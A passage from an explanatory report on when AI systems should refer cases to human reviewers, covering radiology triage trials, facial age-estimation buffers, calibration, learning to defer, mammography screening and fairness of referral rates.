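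Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, tested a commercial AI model at five NHS hospital sites over 12 months. They ran a *silent trial*, in which the model scores real cases as they come in but staff do not act on its output. Its mistakes can't harm anyone, and hospitals can see how the model performs on their own patients and equipment. But a silent trial can't show how radiologists would behave once they started to rely on the model.

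The model processed 63,083 scans from adults and classified 50,661 (80%) as abnormal and 12,422 (20%) as normal. Measured against the radiologists' reports, its sensitivity was 97% and its specificity 35%. Because the model tended to classify scans as abnormal, radiologists would still have to read four scans in five.

Of the scans that the model called normal, 94% had a normal report. The other 6%, about 750 scans, overstates the risk of letting the model clear patients by itself, because the program that sorted the written reports into normal and abnormal also made mistakes. Experts reviewed the disagreements, set aside 412 as errors by that program, and judged 31 of the rest to be clinically significant misses by the model. Most of these misses involved abnormalities that were faint or overlapped with other structures.

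Storey and colleagues report a rate of significant misses of 0.05%, or 31 of 63,083 scans. As a share of the 12,422 scans the model called normal, the rate is about 0.25%, or one in 400. The second figure matters if the model clears scans alone, because only the patients it clears are exposed to its misses. A radiologist would read the other 50,661 scans anyway. Including them in the total cuts the rate to about a fifth without making any cleared patient safer, and a hospital could lower it further by adding scans that are obviously abnormal.

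With one significant miss for about every 400 readings that radiologists skipped, the five sites together would have sent out a wrong "normal" report about every 12 days. A hospital that would pay for more than 400 readings to prevent one such miss should not let the model clear all of these scans, though it might still let the model clear those with the lowest scores.

The 31 misses also include only abnormalities that a radiologist had caught. The experts reviewed scans on which the model and the radiologist disagreed, so they would not have seen an abnormality that both overlooked. Automatic clearance would have left those patients no worse off, but the true share of cleared scans with an abnormality is probably higher than 0.25%.

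Storey and colleagues suggest that nearly a fifth of scans could move down the queue for a radiologist to read later, rather than being cleared automatically. A miss would then usually cause a delay instead of a false all-clear, so A would be smaller and the hospital could tolerate more misses.

### The Danish study and the last scans cleared

An earlier study, *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, did consider reports with no radiologist involved. Louis Lind Plesner and colleagues used existing scans taken at four Danish hospitals between 1 and 12 January 2020. The study included 1,961 patients with one scan each, according to *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), a press release from RSNA, the radiology society that published the study. Two chest radiologists judged 1,231 scans "remarkable", meaning they showed something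 worth reporting, and 730 unremarkable.

The researchers tried several thresholds. At the strictest, which kept sensitivity at 99.9%, the software cleared 24.5% of the unremarkable scans and missed about 1 in every 1,000 abnormal ones. At 98% sensitivity, it cleared 52.7% of the unremarkable scans but missed about 20 in every 1,000 abnormal ones.

| Sensitivity | Unremarkable scans cleared | Remarkable scans cleared by mistake | Share of cleared scans that are remarkable |
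|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 | 1 | 0.7% |
| 98% | 385 | 25 | 6% |
| Added by the looser threshold | 206 | 23 | 10% |

At the looser threshold, 6% of all cleared scans are remarkable, but the share is 10% among the scans that the looser threshold adds. Chow's rule depends on the 10% figure, because a hospital deciding whether to loosen its threshold has to judge whether the additional scans are worth clearing. The low rate among the easiest scans doesn't help with that decision. Many of these findings would not have been urgent, so the rate of serious harm is lower than 10%.

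The radiologists' own reports had missed 158 of the 1,231 remarkable scans, a sensitivity of 87.2%. When the researchers set the software to the same sensitivity, its misses were on average more serious than the radiologists'. Plesner thought this was probably because radiologists consider the patient's condition when they read a scan and the software does not. Health Imaging's *AI rules out abnormal findings on chest X-rays, significantly reducing workloads* reports that at 95.4% sensitivity the software's rate of critical misses was just over 1%, about the same as in the radiologists' reports. So the software had to find considerably more abnormalities than the radiologists did to roughly match their rate of critical misses.

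The simple cost formula uses the same value of A for every wrong clearance. If the machine's misses are worse than the reviewer's, A should be higher for the machine, and the threshold for clearing should be lower than the formula gives.

Plesner said that more than 20% of all the chest X-rays in the Danish study could have been reported automatically, and called for a test on new patients before wide use. The NHS trial was such a test, with about 32 times as many scans. It found 35% specificity at 97% sensitivity, which was worse than the Danish study's 52.7% at 98%. The studies defined "normal" differently and used different sources for their correct answers, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the software. The NHS trial is still the better guide to what a hospital should expect, because it was larger and used routine cases.

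### Age checks with a buffer

Facial age estimation is a go/refer system that many people will meet in a shop or on a website. A neural network estimates a person's age from a photograph. If the law sets a minimum age of 18, the seller sets a higher buffer age, commonly 25, because the software would often estimate a 17-year-old's age as 19. Anyone whose estimated age is at least 25 goes ahead (the "go"), and everyone else has to prove their age (the "refer").

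In a shop, a cashier can then check the date of birth on an identity document. This gives the cashier much better evidence than the software had, whereas a radiologist who reviews a referred scan is looking at the same image as the software. The better evidence and the speed of the check both favour a high buffer. But an adult without a document will be turned away, which is a wrong refusal even though the software never refused anyone. Online, the second check may be done by other software, in which case the system is go/refer in form but no person decides.

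The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests this software on about eleven million photographs from visa, immigration, border and police records. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports the share of people of each age whom the software judges to be older than the buffer. NIST (2026) calls this a "false positive rate", because in this field a positive result means that the person appears old enough. The rate measures wrong clearances for 17-year-olds, but for 20-year-olds it does so only where the legal age is 21. Where the legal age is 18, a 20-year-old who passes has been cleared correctly, and one who doesn't is an adult sent for an unnecessary check.

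The figures below are from the August 2025 update of the NIST report. They are based on photographs taken at immigration offices and are averaged across men and women from six regions of the world.

| Software | 17-year-olds passed, buffer 25 | 17-year-olds passed, buffer 28 | 20-year-olds sent for a check, buffer 25 | 20-year-olds sent for a check, buffer 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia-002 | 1.9% | 0.7% | 90% | 97% |
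| Regula-000 | 2.4% | 0.5% | 88% | 97% |
| Yoti-003 | 6.7% | 1.9% | 76% | 93% |
| Viante-000 | 37.3% | 9.5% | 31% | 72% |

The software that passes the fewest minors also sends nearly every 20-year-old for a check. Viante's program looks far worse than Yoti's at the same buffer age, partly because it tends to estimate higher ages. With a buffer of 28, its trade-off is similar to that of Yoti's program with a buffer of 25. A buyer who compares products at a single buffer age could therefore conclude that one is less accurate when a different buffer would give similar results.

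More recent results show the same pattern. Biometric Update's *Beyond accuracy*, an analysis of NIST results from 2026, reports that a newer program, ROC-002, passed 14.0% of 20-year-olds at a buffer of 25 and 3.6% at 28. Yoti-004 passed 16.4% and 3.7%. Where the legal age is 18, both programs would therefore send about 85% of 20-year-olds for a check at a buffer of 25 and about 96% at 28.

Wrong clearances of minors have become less common, though most of the gain came early. Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST* reports that in NIST's first round, in May 2024, the rates at a buffer of 25 ranged from 4.7% to 35.3%. By August 2025 the lowest rate was 1.9%. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that in May 2026 a program from Dermalog had the lowest, at 1.7%. That figure has a margin of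 error of one percentage point, so the drop from 1.9% is hardly evidence of further progress.

### What a larger buffer buys

Suppose 100 people aged 17 and 1,000 aged 20 try to buy alcohol where the legal age is 18, and the seller uses Regula's program. With a buffer of 25, two or three of the 17-year-olds pass unchecked and 880 of the 20-year-olds have to show a document. With a buffer of 28, about two fewer minors pass and 89 more of the 20-year-olds are checked. On these numbers, the larger buffer is worthwhile if stopping one sale to a minor justifies about 47 extra checks of adults. The real number of extra checks per sale stopped would be higher, because many customers in their middle and late twenties would also have to show a document.

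Where the legal age is 21, as it is for alcohol in the United States, the buffer must also be higher. Hanaoka and colleagues found that Regula's program passed 1.2% of women and girls aged 14 to 20 at a buffer of 28, and 0.4% at 31. For men and boys the rates were 0.5% and 0.2%.

Average error is a poor guide to setting these thresholds. For people aged 18 to 24 in the same photographs, Regula's estimates were off by 2.2 years on average. But a 17-year-old passes a buffer of 25 only if the software guesses at least eight years too high, so the frequency of such large overestimates matters more than the average. Guessing 14 for a 17-year-old adds as much to the average error as guessing 20, but underestimates never let a minor pass. Biometric Update's *NIST age estimation results show why rankings change by use case*, which covers up to 61 programs, found that ROC's program led on general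 accuracy, while Intellicheck's passed the fewest underage people at the drinking-age thresholds.

A single buffer also produces different error rates for different groups. At a buffer of 25, Regula's program passed about 7% of 17-year-old women born in East Africa and about 1% of those born in East Asia. The inconvenience to adults varies by group too. *Beyond accuracy* reports that, across the programs NIST tested, about 51% of 24-year-old women born in Eastern Europe passed at 25, so nearly half would have to prove their age. Raising the buffer for everyone lets fewer 17-year-olds pass but makes more adults prove their age.

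Sellers with worse cameras should also expect worse results than these tables show. The immigration offices used plain backgrounds and had people take off their glasses. NIST found that the software generally did worse on webcam pictures from border crossings, where people often faced away from the camera or stood in poor light. NIST did not test people who wore make-up or a disguise to look older. A shop that chooses its buffer from the office photographs may therefore pass more minors than it planned, and can find out only by testing the software on pictures from its own cameras.

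## How the system chooses which cases to refer

Thresholds based on costs send the right cases to a person only if the model's scores are calibrated and the reviewer is about equally reliable at every score. Neural networks' scores are often miscalibrated, and most reviewers are better at some cases than others. More complex selection rules are designed to correct for these problems, but they need more data, sometimes including records of what reviewers decided.

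### Referring the middling scores

The simplest rule is to refer the cases the model is least confident about. *Confidence* is the probability the model assigns to the more likely answer. A score of 0.9 means 90% confidence that the case is bad, and a score of 0.1 means 90% confidence that it is good. Confidence is lowest at 0.5, so the rule refers cases with scores in a band around 0.5, or around some other value if one kind of mistake is worse than the other.

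A network that chooses among more than two answers has one output sum for each answer. It converts the sums to probabilities with the *softmax* function, which raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each sum and divides each result by the total. Sums of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, so the network's confidence is 67%.

Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, describe how developers usually set the threshold. Developers measure the model's confidence on *held-out* cases, which are past cases not used in training. If reviewers have time for 20% of cases, developers set the threshold so that 20% of the held-out cases fall below it. Training cases could give a misleading threshold because the network has adjusted its weights to fit them.

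### Overconfidence and recalibration

The usual training loss, cross-entropy, encourages a network to become too confident. Suppose a network already gets every training case right, with 90% confidence. The loss is then about 0.1 per case. Raising confidence to 99% cuts it to 0.01, so training keeps pushing the scores towards 0 and 1 even though the network already gets every training case right. The network will still make some mistakes on new cases, now with high confidence.

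*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared an older 5-layer network with a newer 110-layer one on photographs in 100 categories. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The newer one was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. During one training run, the newer network's error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities got worse. A developer who keeps whichever version makes the fewest mistakes may therefore end up with a poorly calibrated one.

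An overconfident model leads to too few referrals. If 9% of the cases that a model scores at 1% turn out to be bad, an organisation that clears everything below 2% will clear cases it meant a person to check.

To correct the scores, developers leave the network's weights alone and fit a small adjustment to held-out cases with known outcomes. In *Platt scaling*, they multiply the network's final sum by one number and add another before applying the logistic curve, and choose the two numbers that give the lowest cross-entropy on the held-out cases. *Temperature scaling* is simpler still, since it only divides the sum by a single number, the temperature. Guo and colleagues found that it was often the most effective method they tried. A temperature of 2 has the following effect:

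| Final sum | Original score | Score after dividing the sum by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −4.6 | 1% | 9% |
| −2.2 | 10% | 25% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2.2 | 90% | 75% |
| 4.6 | 99% | 91% |

With a clearance threshold of 2%, a case in the top row would get a "go" before recalibration and a referral after it.

Another method, *histogram binning*, groups the held-out cases by score and replaces each group's scores with the observed frequency. If 24 of the 400 held-out cases that scored below 5% were bad, every new case in that range gets a score of 6%. This doesn't require the error to have a particular shape, but it needs many cases in each group, which are hard to get when the outcome is rare.

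Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can change which cases an organisation refers if it uses a fixed threshold, but not if it refers a fixed number of cases, starting with those nearest 50%.

These corrections also depend on new cases resembling the held-out ones. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that some later networks were underconfident rather than overconfident. Even after temperature scaling, calibration got worse for all the models when the test data differed from the training data.

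### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar cases

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a model to abstain. A case is *ambiguous* if similar past cases turned out differently. For example, two borrowers may have identical application files, but one defaults and the other repays. More training data of the same kind won't separate them, because the files don't record what made the difference. A case can also be ambiguous to a model that is too simple to represent the real pattern. A case is *unfamiliar* if it is very different from anything in the training data, perhaps because a sensor is broken, the population has changed, or someone has designed the case to cause a wrong prediction.

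Ambiguous cases tend to get middling scores, so a confidence rule can find them. Referring them helps if the reviewer can get better evidence, such as a letter from the applicant's employer.

Unfamiliar cases are harder to catch, because the network may give them extremely high confidence scores. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for a very common type of network, whose units use the *ReLU* function. This function passes on a sum if it is positive and otherwise passes on zero. A network of such units divides the possible inputs into finitely many patches and applies one straight-line formula in each. An input moved far enough in one direction therefore ends up in a patch that goes on forever, where the output sums keep changing at a steady rate.

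Suppose a lender trains such a network on applicants with incomes up to $150,000. At $150,000, with everything else fixed, the final sum is −2, which gives a 12% risk of default, and the sum falls by 1 for every extra $25,000. At $250,000 the sum is −6 and the risk is 0.2%. If a clerk adds a zero to an income of $100,000, the sum becomes −36 and the score is practically zero. The system would approve that loan automatically, with a more confident score than any ordinary applicant gets, even though no training case had an income above $150,000.

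Hein and colleagues showed that, under a very mild condition, confidence approaches 100% in almost every direction as the input moves away from the training data. Temperature scaling can't prevent this, because dividing a sum by 2, for example, doesn't stop it from growing without limit. A confidence threshold doesn't help either, since the confidence in these cases is far above it. Under go/refer, an unfamiliar case with a very low score gets a "go", and no reviewer sees it.

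The proof applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, such as an income entered on a form, and not to bounded inputs such as the brightness of a pixel. But the problem also occurs with bounded inputs. Hein and colleagues cite earlier reports of confident predictions on images unlike the training data, including in medical diagnosis.

One remedy is a separate check that compares each case with the training data before the model scores it. Ruggieri and Pugnana mention a medical system that withholds predictions for patients younger than those in its training data. Another check uses a network trained to compress and rebuild the training cases. If it rebuilds a new case badly, that case is probably unlike the training data.

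Developers can also change the model itself. Hein and colleagues added artificial noise images to the training data and penalised the network for being confident about them. This lowered its confidence on noise and on unrelated photographs, while its error rate on the original task stayed similar. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra output class and proves that this class gets the highest score when an input is far enough from the training data.

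A guarantee about very distant inputs is less useful for a case only slightly out of the ordinary, such as a scan from a new machine with different contrast. Checks for unfamiliar cases also need thresholds, and a strict threshold will refer many cases that are unusual in ways that don't matter.

### Learning to defer

A model's uncertainty is a reason to refer a case only if the reviewer is likely to do better. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) calls referral on this basis *learning to defer*. Its example is a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. A confidence rule would send these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty.

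Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the rule that minimises mistakes, which is to refer a case when the reviewer is at least as likely as the model to be right. The invented example below compares this rule with one that refers cases when the model's confidence is under 75%. Each row represents 100 patients.

| Skin lesion | Model right | Doctor right | Confidence rule | Comparison rule |
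|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 97% | 95% | Model decides | Model decides |
| Next to a scar | 80% | 92% | Model decides | Doctor decides |
| Without pigment | 60% | 52% | Doctor decides | Model decides |

Both rules refer 100 of the 300 patients. The confidence rule leads to 71 mistakes (3 + 20 + 48) and the comparison rule to 51 (3 + 8 + 40). The comparison rule does better only because it sends the doctor different patients.

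A hospital would do better to order a biopsy for the unpigmented lesions than to rely on either the machine or the doctor. The comparison rule can only choose between those two. It also assumes that the machine may either clear a lesion or call it cancer. In a go/refer design the machine can only clear lesions, so a doctor would still get the unpigmented ones that the model classifies as cancer.

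### Training the model and the referral rule together

The goal of learning to defer is to minimise the total number of final mistakes, meaning the model's mistakes on the cases it keeps plus the reviewer's mistakes on the cases it refers. Training can't easily minimise this count, because a tiny change to a weight usually leaves the count unchanged, so Mozannar and Sontag replaced it with a smoother loss.

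The network has an extra output for "refer", and softmax turns all the outputs into shares that add up to 1. For every training case, the loss includes the usual cross-entropy penalty on the true answer's share. If the reviewer got the case right, the loss also includes the same kind of penalty on the "refer" share. Training therefore raises the "refer" share for the kinds of case that the reviewer tends to get right.

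Suppose that 60% of cases of a certain kind are bad and the reviewer is right about 80% of them. The shares that minimise the loss are 0.6/1.8 (33%) for "bad", 0.4/1.8 (22%) for "good" and 0.8/1.8 (44%) for "refer". "Refer" has the largest share, so the case goes to the reviewer. If the reviewer were right only half the time, the shares would be 40%, 27% and 33%, and the model would label the case "bad" itself.

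A simpler method trains one model to predict the outcome and another to predict whether the reviewer will be right, then compares the two predictions. With enough data and sufficiently flexible models, this method leads to the same rule as joint training. Joint training can be better when data are scarce, because it can focus the model on cases that the reviewer handles less well. In one of Mozannar and Sontag's tests, with 2,000 training images and a simulated reviewer who was perfect on half of the categories, joint training gave 70% accuracy and the two-model method 62%.

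Either way, developers need past cases that record the reviewer's decision as well as the true outcome. Many organisations lack such records. A lender doesn't learn whether the people it turned away would have repaid, so it can't tell how often its underwriters were wrong to refuse. The records must also include the reviewers' decisions on easy cases. If reviewers have only ever seen flagged files, developers can learn little from the records about how well those reviewers would judge the rest.

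Mozannar and Sontag also tested what happens when human decisions are available for only some cases. They had about 5,000 training images with human answers and 50,000 without. They used the smaller set to predict where people would make mistakes in the larger one, and trained on those predictions. The combined system was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the two-model method and 95.2% for the simulated person alone. But it referred 48% of the images, compared with about 21% for the two-model method, so an organisation that pays for each review might reasonably prefer the two-model method.

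### Evidence from eye scans and simulated judges

In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) tested this kind of selection with real doctors' judgements. They used photographs of the back of the eye that doctors check for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. Several doctors had graded each test image independently. The researchers estimated how likely the doctors and the algorithm were to be wrong about each image, and gave the algorithm the images where it had the greatest advantage.

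Doctors alone had an error rate of about 5.5%, and the algorithm alone had a rate of about 4%. Dividing the images between them in the best way lowered the rate to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the images, which suggests that a hospital could automate many of them even if it considered a machine's mistake much worse than a doctor's.

Part of the gain came from reassigning doctors' time. If the algorithm handles half of the images, two doctors can read each of the others without increasing the total number of readings. A hospital that used the algorithm to cut staff would lose this part of the gain.

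Madras and colleagues simulated their human decision-makers because real decisions were hard to obtain and evaluate. In one experiment, they used criminal-justice records to predict reoffending and made the simulated judge unreliable by reversing 30% of its answers on younger defendants. The model learned to refer fewer young defendants and more older ones, and the best combinations of model and judge were more accurate than either alone.

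The experiment shows that the method can find a reviewer's weak spots when they follow a clear pattern. It is poor evidence about courts, because the simulated judge's extra information was whether the defendant had gone on to commit a violent offence, which no real judge could know at the time.

### Several reviewers and an uncertain referral rule

Most organisations have more than one reviewer, and reviewers differ in skill. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes how researchers have extended learning to defer so that the system also chooses which expert gets a case. In principle, it estimates each person's chance of being right and picks the person with the highest, after allowing for what each one costs. This requires a record of every reviewer's past decisions, which a new employee doesn't have.

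*Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, 2026) adds methods that send a case to several experts at once. Cancer treatment, for example, may need a radiologist, a pathologist and an oncologist. Montreuil also lists practical weaknesses in existing methods. They perform worse when the data change, and most assume a fixed set of experts, although doctors go off shift. An attacker who can alter the inputs may also be able to steer cases to a weaker decision-maker or overload the human experts.

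The referral rule can be wrong, since it depends on estimates of two success rates. *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction* (Fang and Nalisnick, 2026) presents a way to show when the rule is uncertain. *Conformal prediction* uses held-out cases to turn a single answer into a set of plausible answers that includes the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Here the set may contain "refer", "keep" or both. If it contains both, the data don't clearly show who should decide, and an organisation could get a second opinion or choose the safer option. Fang and Nalisnick report safer decisions on tasks such as image recognition and hate speech detection.

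### Language models as the first assessor

Large language models can give a cheap first assessment of a long document, so a system can refer just part of a case to a person. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Should Humans Step In?*, using up to 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. A language model scored each paper on ten aspects, such as originality and the strength of its evidence. A selection rule then determined which aspects a human should assess, and a statistical model combined the human and machine scores to predict the reviewers' average rating.

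The rule favours aspects that matter to the final rating and for which the machine's scores leave much of the variation in human scores unexplained. A large gap between human and machine scores isn't enough by itself. If the language model always scores originality two points too high, subtracting two points corrects the scores without a human check. A human assessment adds much more when the model gives nearly every paper the same originality score.

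The predictions were almost as accurate with human scores for three aspects as with human scores for all ten. This result is probably optimistic, because Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract the scores from existing written reviews instead of having reviewers score each aspect separately. The best three aspects were the same for every paper, so a fixed checklist would have worked as well here as choosing aspects for each paper. Tan and colleagues intend the output as advice and leave the final decision to a person.

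### The MASAI mammography trial

The strongest evidence on routing cases by score comes from breast-cancer screening in Sweden. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or screening with AI support. In the AI group, the system scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

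At least one radiologist read every examination, so this design had no "go" decision. The score determined how much human attention each mammogram received. A mistakenly low score could therefore leave a woman without a second reader, but it couldn't clear her by itself.

In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the final results in January 2026. The main measure was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

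| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval-cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial aimed to show *non-inferiority*, meaning that AI support would not raise the rate by 20% or more. The confidence interval extends only to an 18% increase, so the trial met that standard. The confidence interval also includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the trial did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) overstates the result by presenting the 12% fall as an established benefit.

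The higher sensitivity is better supported, but it needs careful interpretation. According to ecancer, screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group, while interval cancers numbered 82 and 93. The AI group therefore had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given the groups similar numbers of cancers, so many of the extra ones would probably have been caught at a later screening or might never have caused harm. Finding tumours earlier can be valuable, but we can't tell from the trial's two-year results how much these women gained.

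An interim analysis in 2023 found that AI support reduced the number of screen readings by 44%. A 44% reduction from two readings per woman leaves about 1.1, which implies that roughly nine in ten examinations had a single reader.

Radiologists in the AI group also saw marks that the AI had placed on suspicious areas. The marks may have helped a single reader find cancers that would otherwise have needed a second one, so the trial can't isolate the effect of routing. Isolating it would require a comparison group in which radiologists saw the marks but two of them still read every mammogram. The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. It supports replacing many second readings under those conditions, but provides no direct evidence for removing the first reading.

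### Unequal referral between groups

Two groups with the same average risk can have very different referral rates. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 applicants in each group will default, and a lender automatically approves anyone who scores below 2%. Applicants in group A have long credit histories, which let the model separate 800 people with a 1% risk from 200 with a 21% risk. Group B has shorter histories, so the model can identify only 300 people with a 1% risk and gives the other 700 a score of about 7%.

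The scores are calibrated for both groups, yet the lender refers 20% of group A and 70% of group B. Among applicants who would have repaid, it refers 158 people in group A and 653 in group B.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) argues that this kind of treatment can burden the people it is meant to protect. The paper considers hypothetical systems for lending and for predicting reoffending, in which a person decides every case but sees the model's prediction only if the model is sufficiently certain. Groups that are poorly represented in the data more often get a decision without the model's help. In lending, Sargeant and colleagues expect this to mean longer waits and more dependence on which loan officer gets the file. The officer also never sees the uncertain predictions, which may contain some useful information.

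They think this could be indirect discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010. A neutral rule can be unlawful if it puts people with a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Reducing errors is a legitimate aim, but the organisation would have to show that sending uncertain cases to unaided people achieves it. It would also have to consider less harmful options, such as recalibrating the model for the affected group.

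The argument for referral is that a person can supply information missing from the data, such as an applicant's years of reliable rent payments. Sargeant and colleagues accept that this can happen but consider the evidence for it weak. They cite research in which most human overrides either were no better than random or favoured groups that were already better off, although a few decision-makers outperformed the model.

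As with mortgages, referral helps applicants who would otherwise be refused automatically, but not those who would otherwise be approved automatically. In the lending example, the 653 people in group B would all repay, and most would have been approved immediately if the model had known as much about them as about group A. Referral is mainly a burden for them, and the lender could reduce that burden by collecting better data, such as rent payments.

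Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show the reviewer every prediction and attach a warning to the uncertain ones. This keeps everyone in the same process, and they consider it easier to defend legally. They admit it may not improve decisions. A loan officer might refuse an applicant who has a favourable prediction because of the warning attached to it, and applicants from poorly represented groups would get more of these warnings.

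Equal referral rates may not be fair either. Madras and colleagues point out that if reviewers are biased against a group, a less biased model should refer that group's cases less often. In their simulations with a highly biased decision-maker, the model referred the two groups at different rates to offset the bias.

Referring cases to a reviewer who is equally accurate for every group can still widen the gap in error rates between groups. Mozannar and Sontag tested a system that flags hateful or offensive tweets, using a simulated reviewer who was right 90% of the time both for tweets in African-American English and for other tweets. The model alone wrongly flagged innocent tweets in African-American English more often than other innocent tweets, a gap of 23 percentage points. When a confidence-based rule divided the tweets between the model and this reviewer, the gap grew to 45 points.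 With a different simulated reviewer, who made more mistakes on the other tweets, it was 15 points. An organisation therefore has to compare the final error rates for each group, because separate tests of its model and its reviewers don't show whether its final decisions are fair.

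## How people weigh a score against other evidence

In an advisory design, such as GE's use of GENIUS, the person who decides each case sees the model's score alongside documents, test results or the applicant's account. Most AI products for radiologists also work this way. The person has to decide how much the score should change their mind, as does a reviewer in a go/refer design when a referred case arrives with its score.

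### Multiplying odds

The correct way to weigh evidence is Bayes' rule, which uses odds, the number of bad cases for each good one. If 10% of insurance claims are false, the odds that a claim is false are 1 to 9. Each piece of evidence multiplies those odds by how many times more common it is among false claims than among honest ones.

In an invented example, an insurance claim gets a score that is six times as common with false claims as with honest ones. The reviewer then phones the garage named on the claim and hears something three times as common with false claims as with honest ones.

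| | Odds that the claim is false | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| After the score (× 6) | 6 to 9 | 40% |
| After the phone call (× 3) | 18 to 9 | 67% |

To turn odds back into a probability, divide the first number by the sum of both, so 18 to 9 becomes 18/27.

People who combine evidence intuitively often do something closer to averaging. The phone call alone would raise the probability of fraud from 10% to 25%. Averaging that with the score's 40% gives about 33%, which is lower than the score alone, even though both pieces of evidence point to fraud.

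A calibrated score also already includes the base rate. A reviewer who sees "40%" should start from 40% and multiply the odds by 3. Lowering the score first because fraud is rare would count that rarity twice.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The answer of 67% is correct only if the score gives no clue to what the garage will say on the phone once we know whether the claim is false or honest.

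Suppose the second piece of evidence is instead that the customer bought the policy a month before the accident. This too is three times as common among false claims, but the model had the purchase date as an input. If the model used the date properly, its score of 40% already accounts for it, and the answer stays at 40%. A reviewer who multiplies the odds by 3 again because of the date gets 67%, a mistake called *double counting*.

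A suspicious date should make a difference only if the model didn't already use it. In a group of 1,000 claims that all score 40%, for example, 400 are false. If the date was one of the model's inputs, a claim with a recent policy could score as low as 40% only because something else in the file was reassuring. The two offset each other, so recent policies make up no larger a share of the 400 false claims than of the 600 honest ones. If the date wasn't an input, recent policies might appear in 240 of the false claims and 120 of the honest ones, so 67% of the claims with recent policies (240 out of 360) would be false.

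Most real evidence partly overlaps with the model's inputs. The inputs might not include the purchase date but might include how long the person has been a customer, which is related to it. The date might then multiply the odds that the claim is false by 1.5, raising the probability from 40% to 50%. The right factor is how much more common the evidence is among false claims than among honest ones *with the same score*. Few reviewers could estimate that in their heads, and many don't know which inputs the model used.

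### An experiment with 227 radiologists

A radiologist and a neural network that examine the same X-ray share much of their evidence. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested how well radiologists combine their own reading with a network's. The 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford University's health system under four conditions: the X-ray alone, with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The network, CheXpert, had been trained on 224,316 X-rays and used only the image.

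The radiologists used a slider to give the probability of each finding and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covered two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the space around it. Most such findings have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest radiologists to read every case and averaged their probabilities. A finding counted as present if the average was above 50%. A participant's error was the gap between their probability and that standard.

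In one version of the experiment, 159 radiologists each read 60 patients once, 15 in each of four conditions. In another, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repeat readings. The other 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The repeat readings showed how a radiologist's estimate for the same patient changed when the AI's prediction was available.

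The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Given one patient with a finding and one without, it gave the higher score to the patient with the finding 85% of the time. A formula that combined the AI's score with a radiologist's estimate did so 88% of the time, so using both could be better than using the AI alone.

Radiologists who saw the AI's predictions moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's, but their average error did not improve significantly, and they took about 4% longer. Clinical history reduced the average error by 4%, which is less than one percentage point of an average error of about 22 points. The five experts who set the standard had also read the histories, so participants who saw them were working from the same material as the experts. However, the results held up under several other ways of setting the standard.

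On average, the gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists who saw the AI's probability made smaller errors when it was near zero and larger errors when it was in the middle of the range. Seeing it also improved the judgments of radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure, and worsened those of radiologists who would have been confident that a finding was absent.

### How the radiologists went wrong

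Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source, using the logarithm of the odds so that pieces of evidence could be added together. Someone who combines evidence correctly gives a weight of 1 both to their own evidence and to whatever the AI adds to it. The radiologists gave their own reading a weight of 0.88 and the AI a weight of 0.26.

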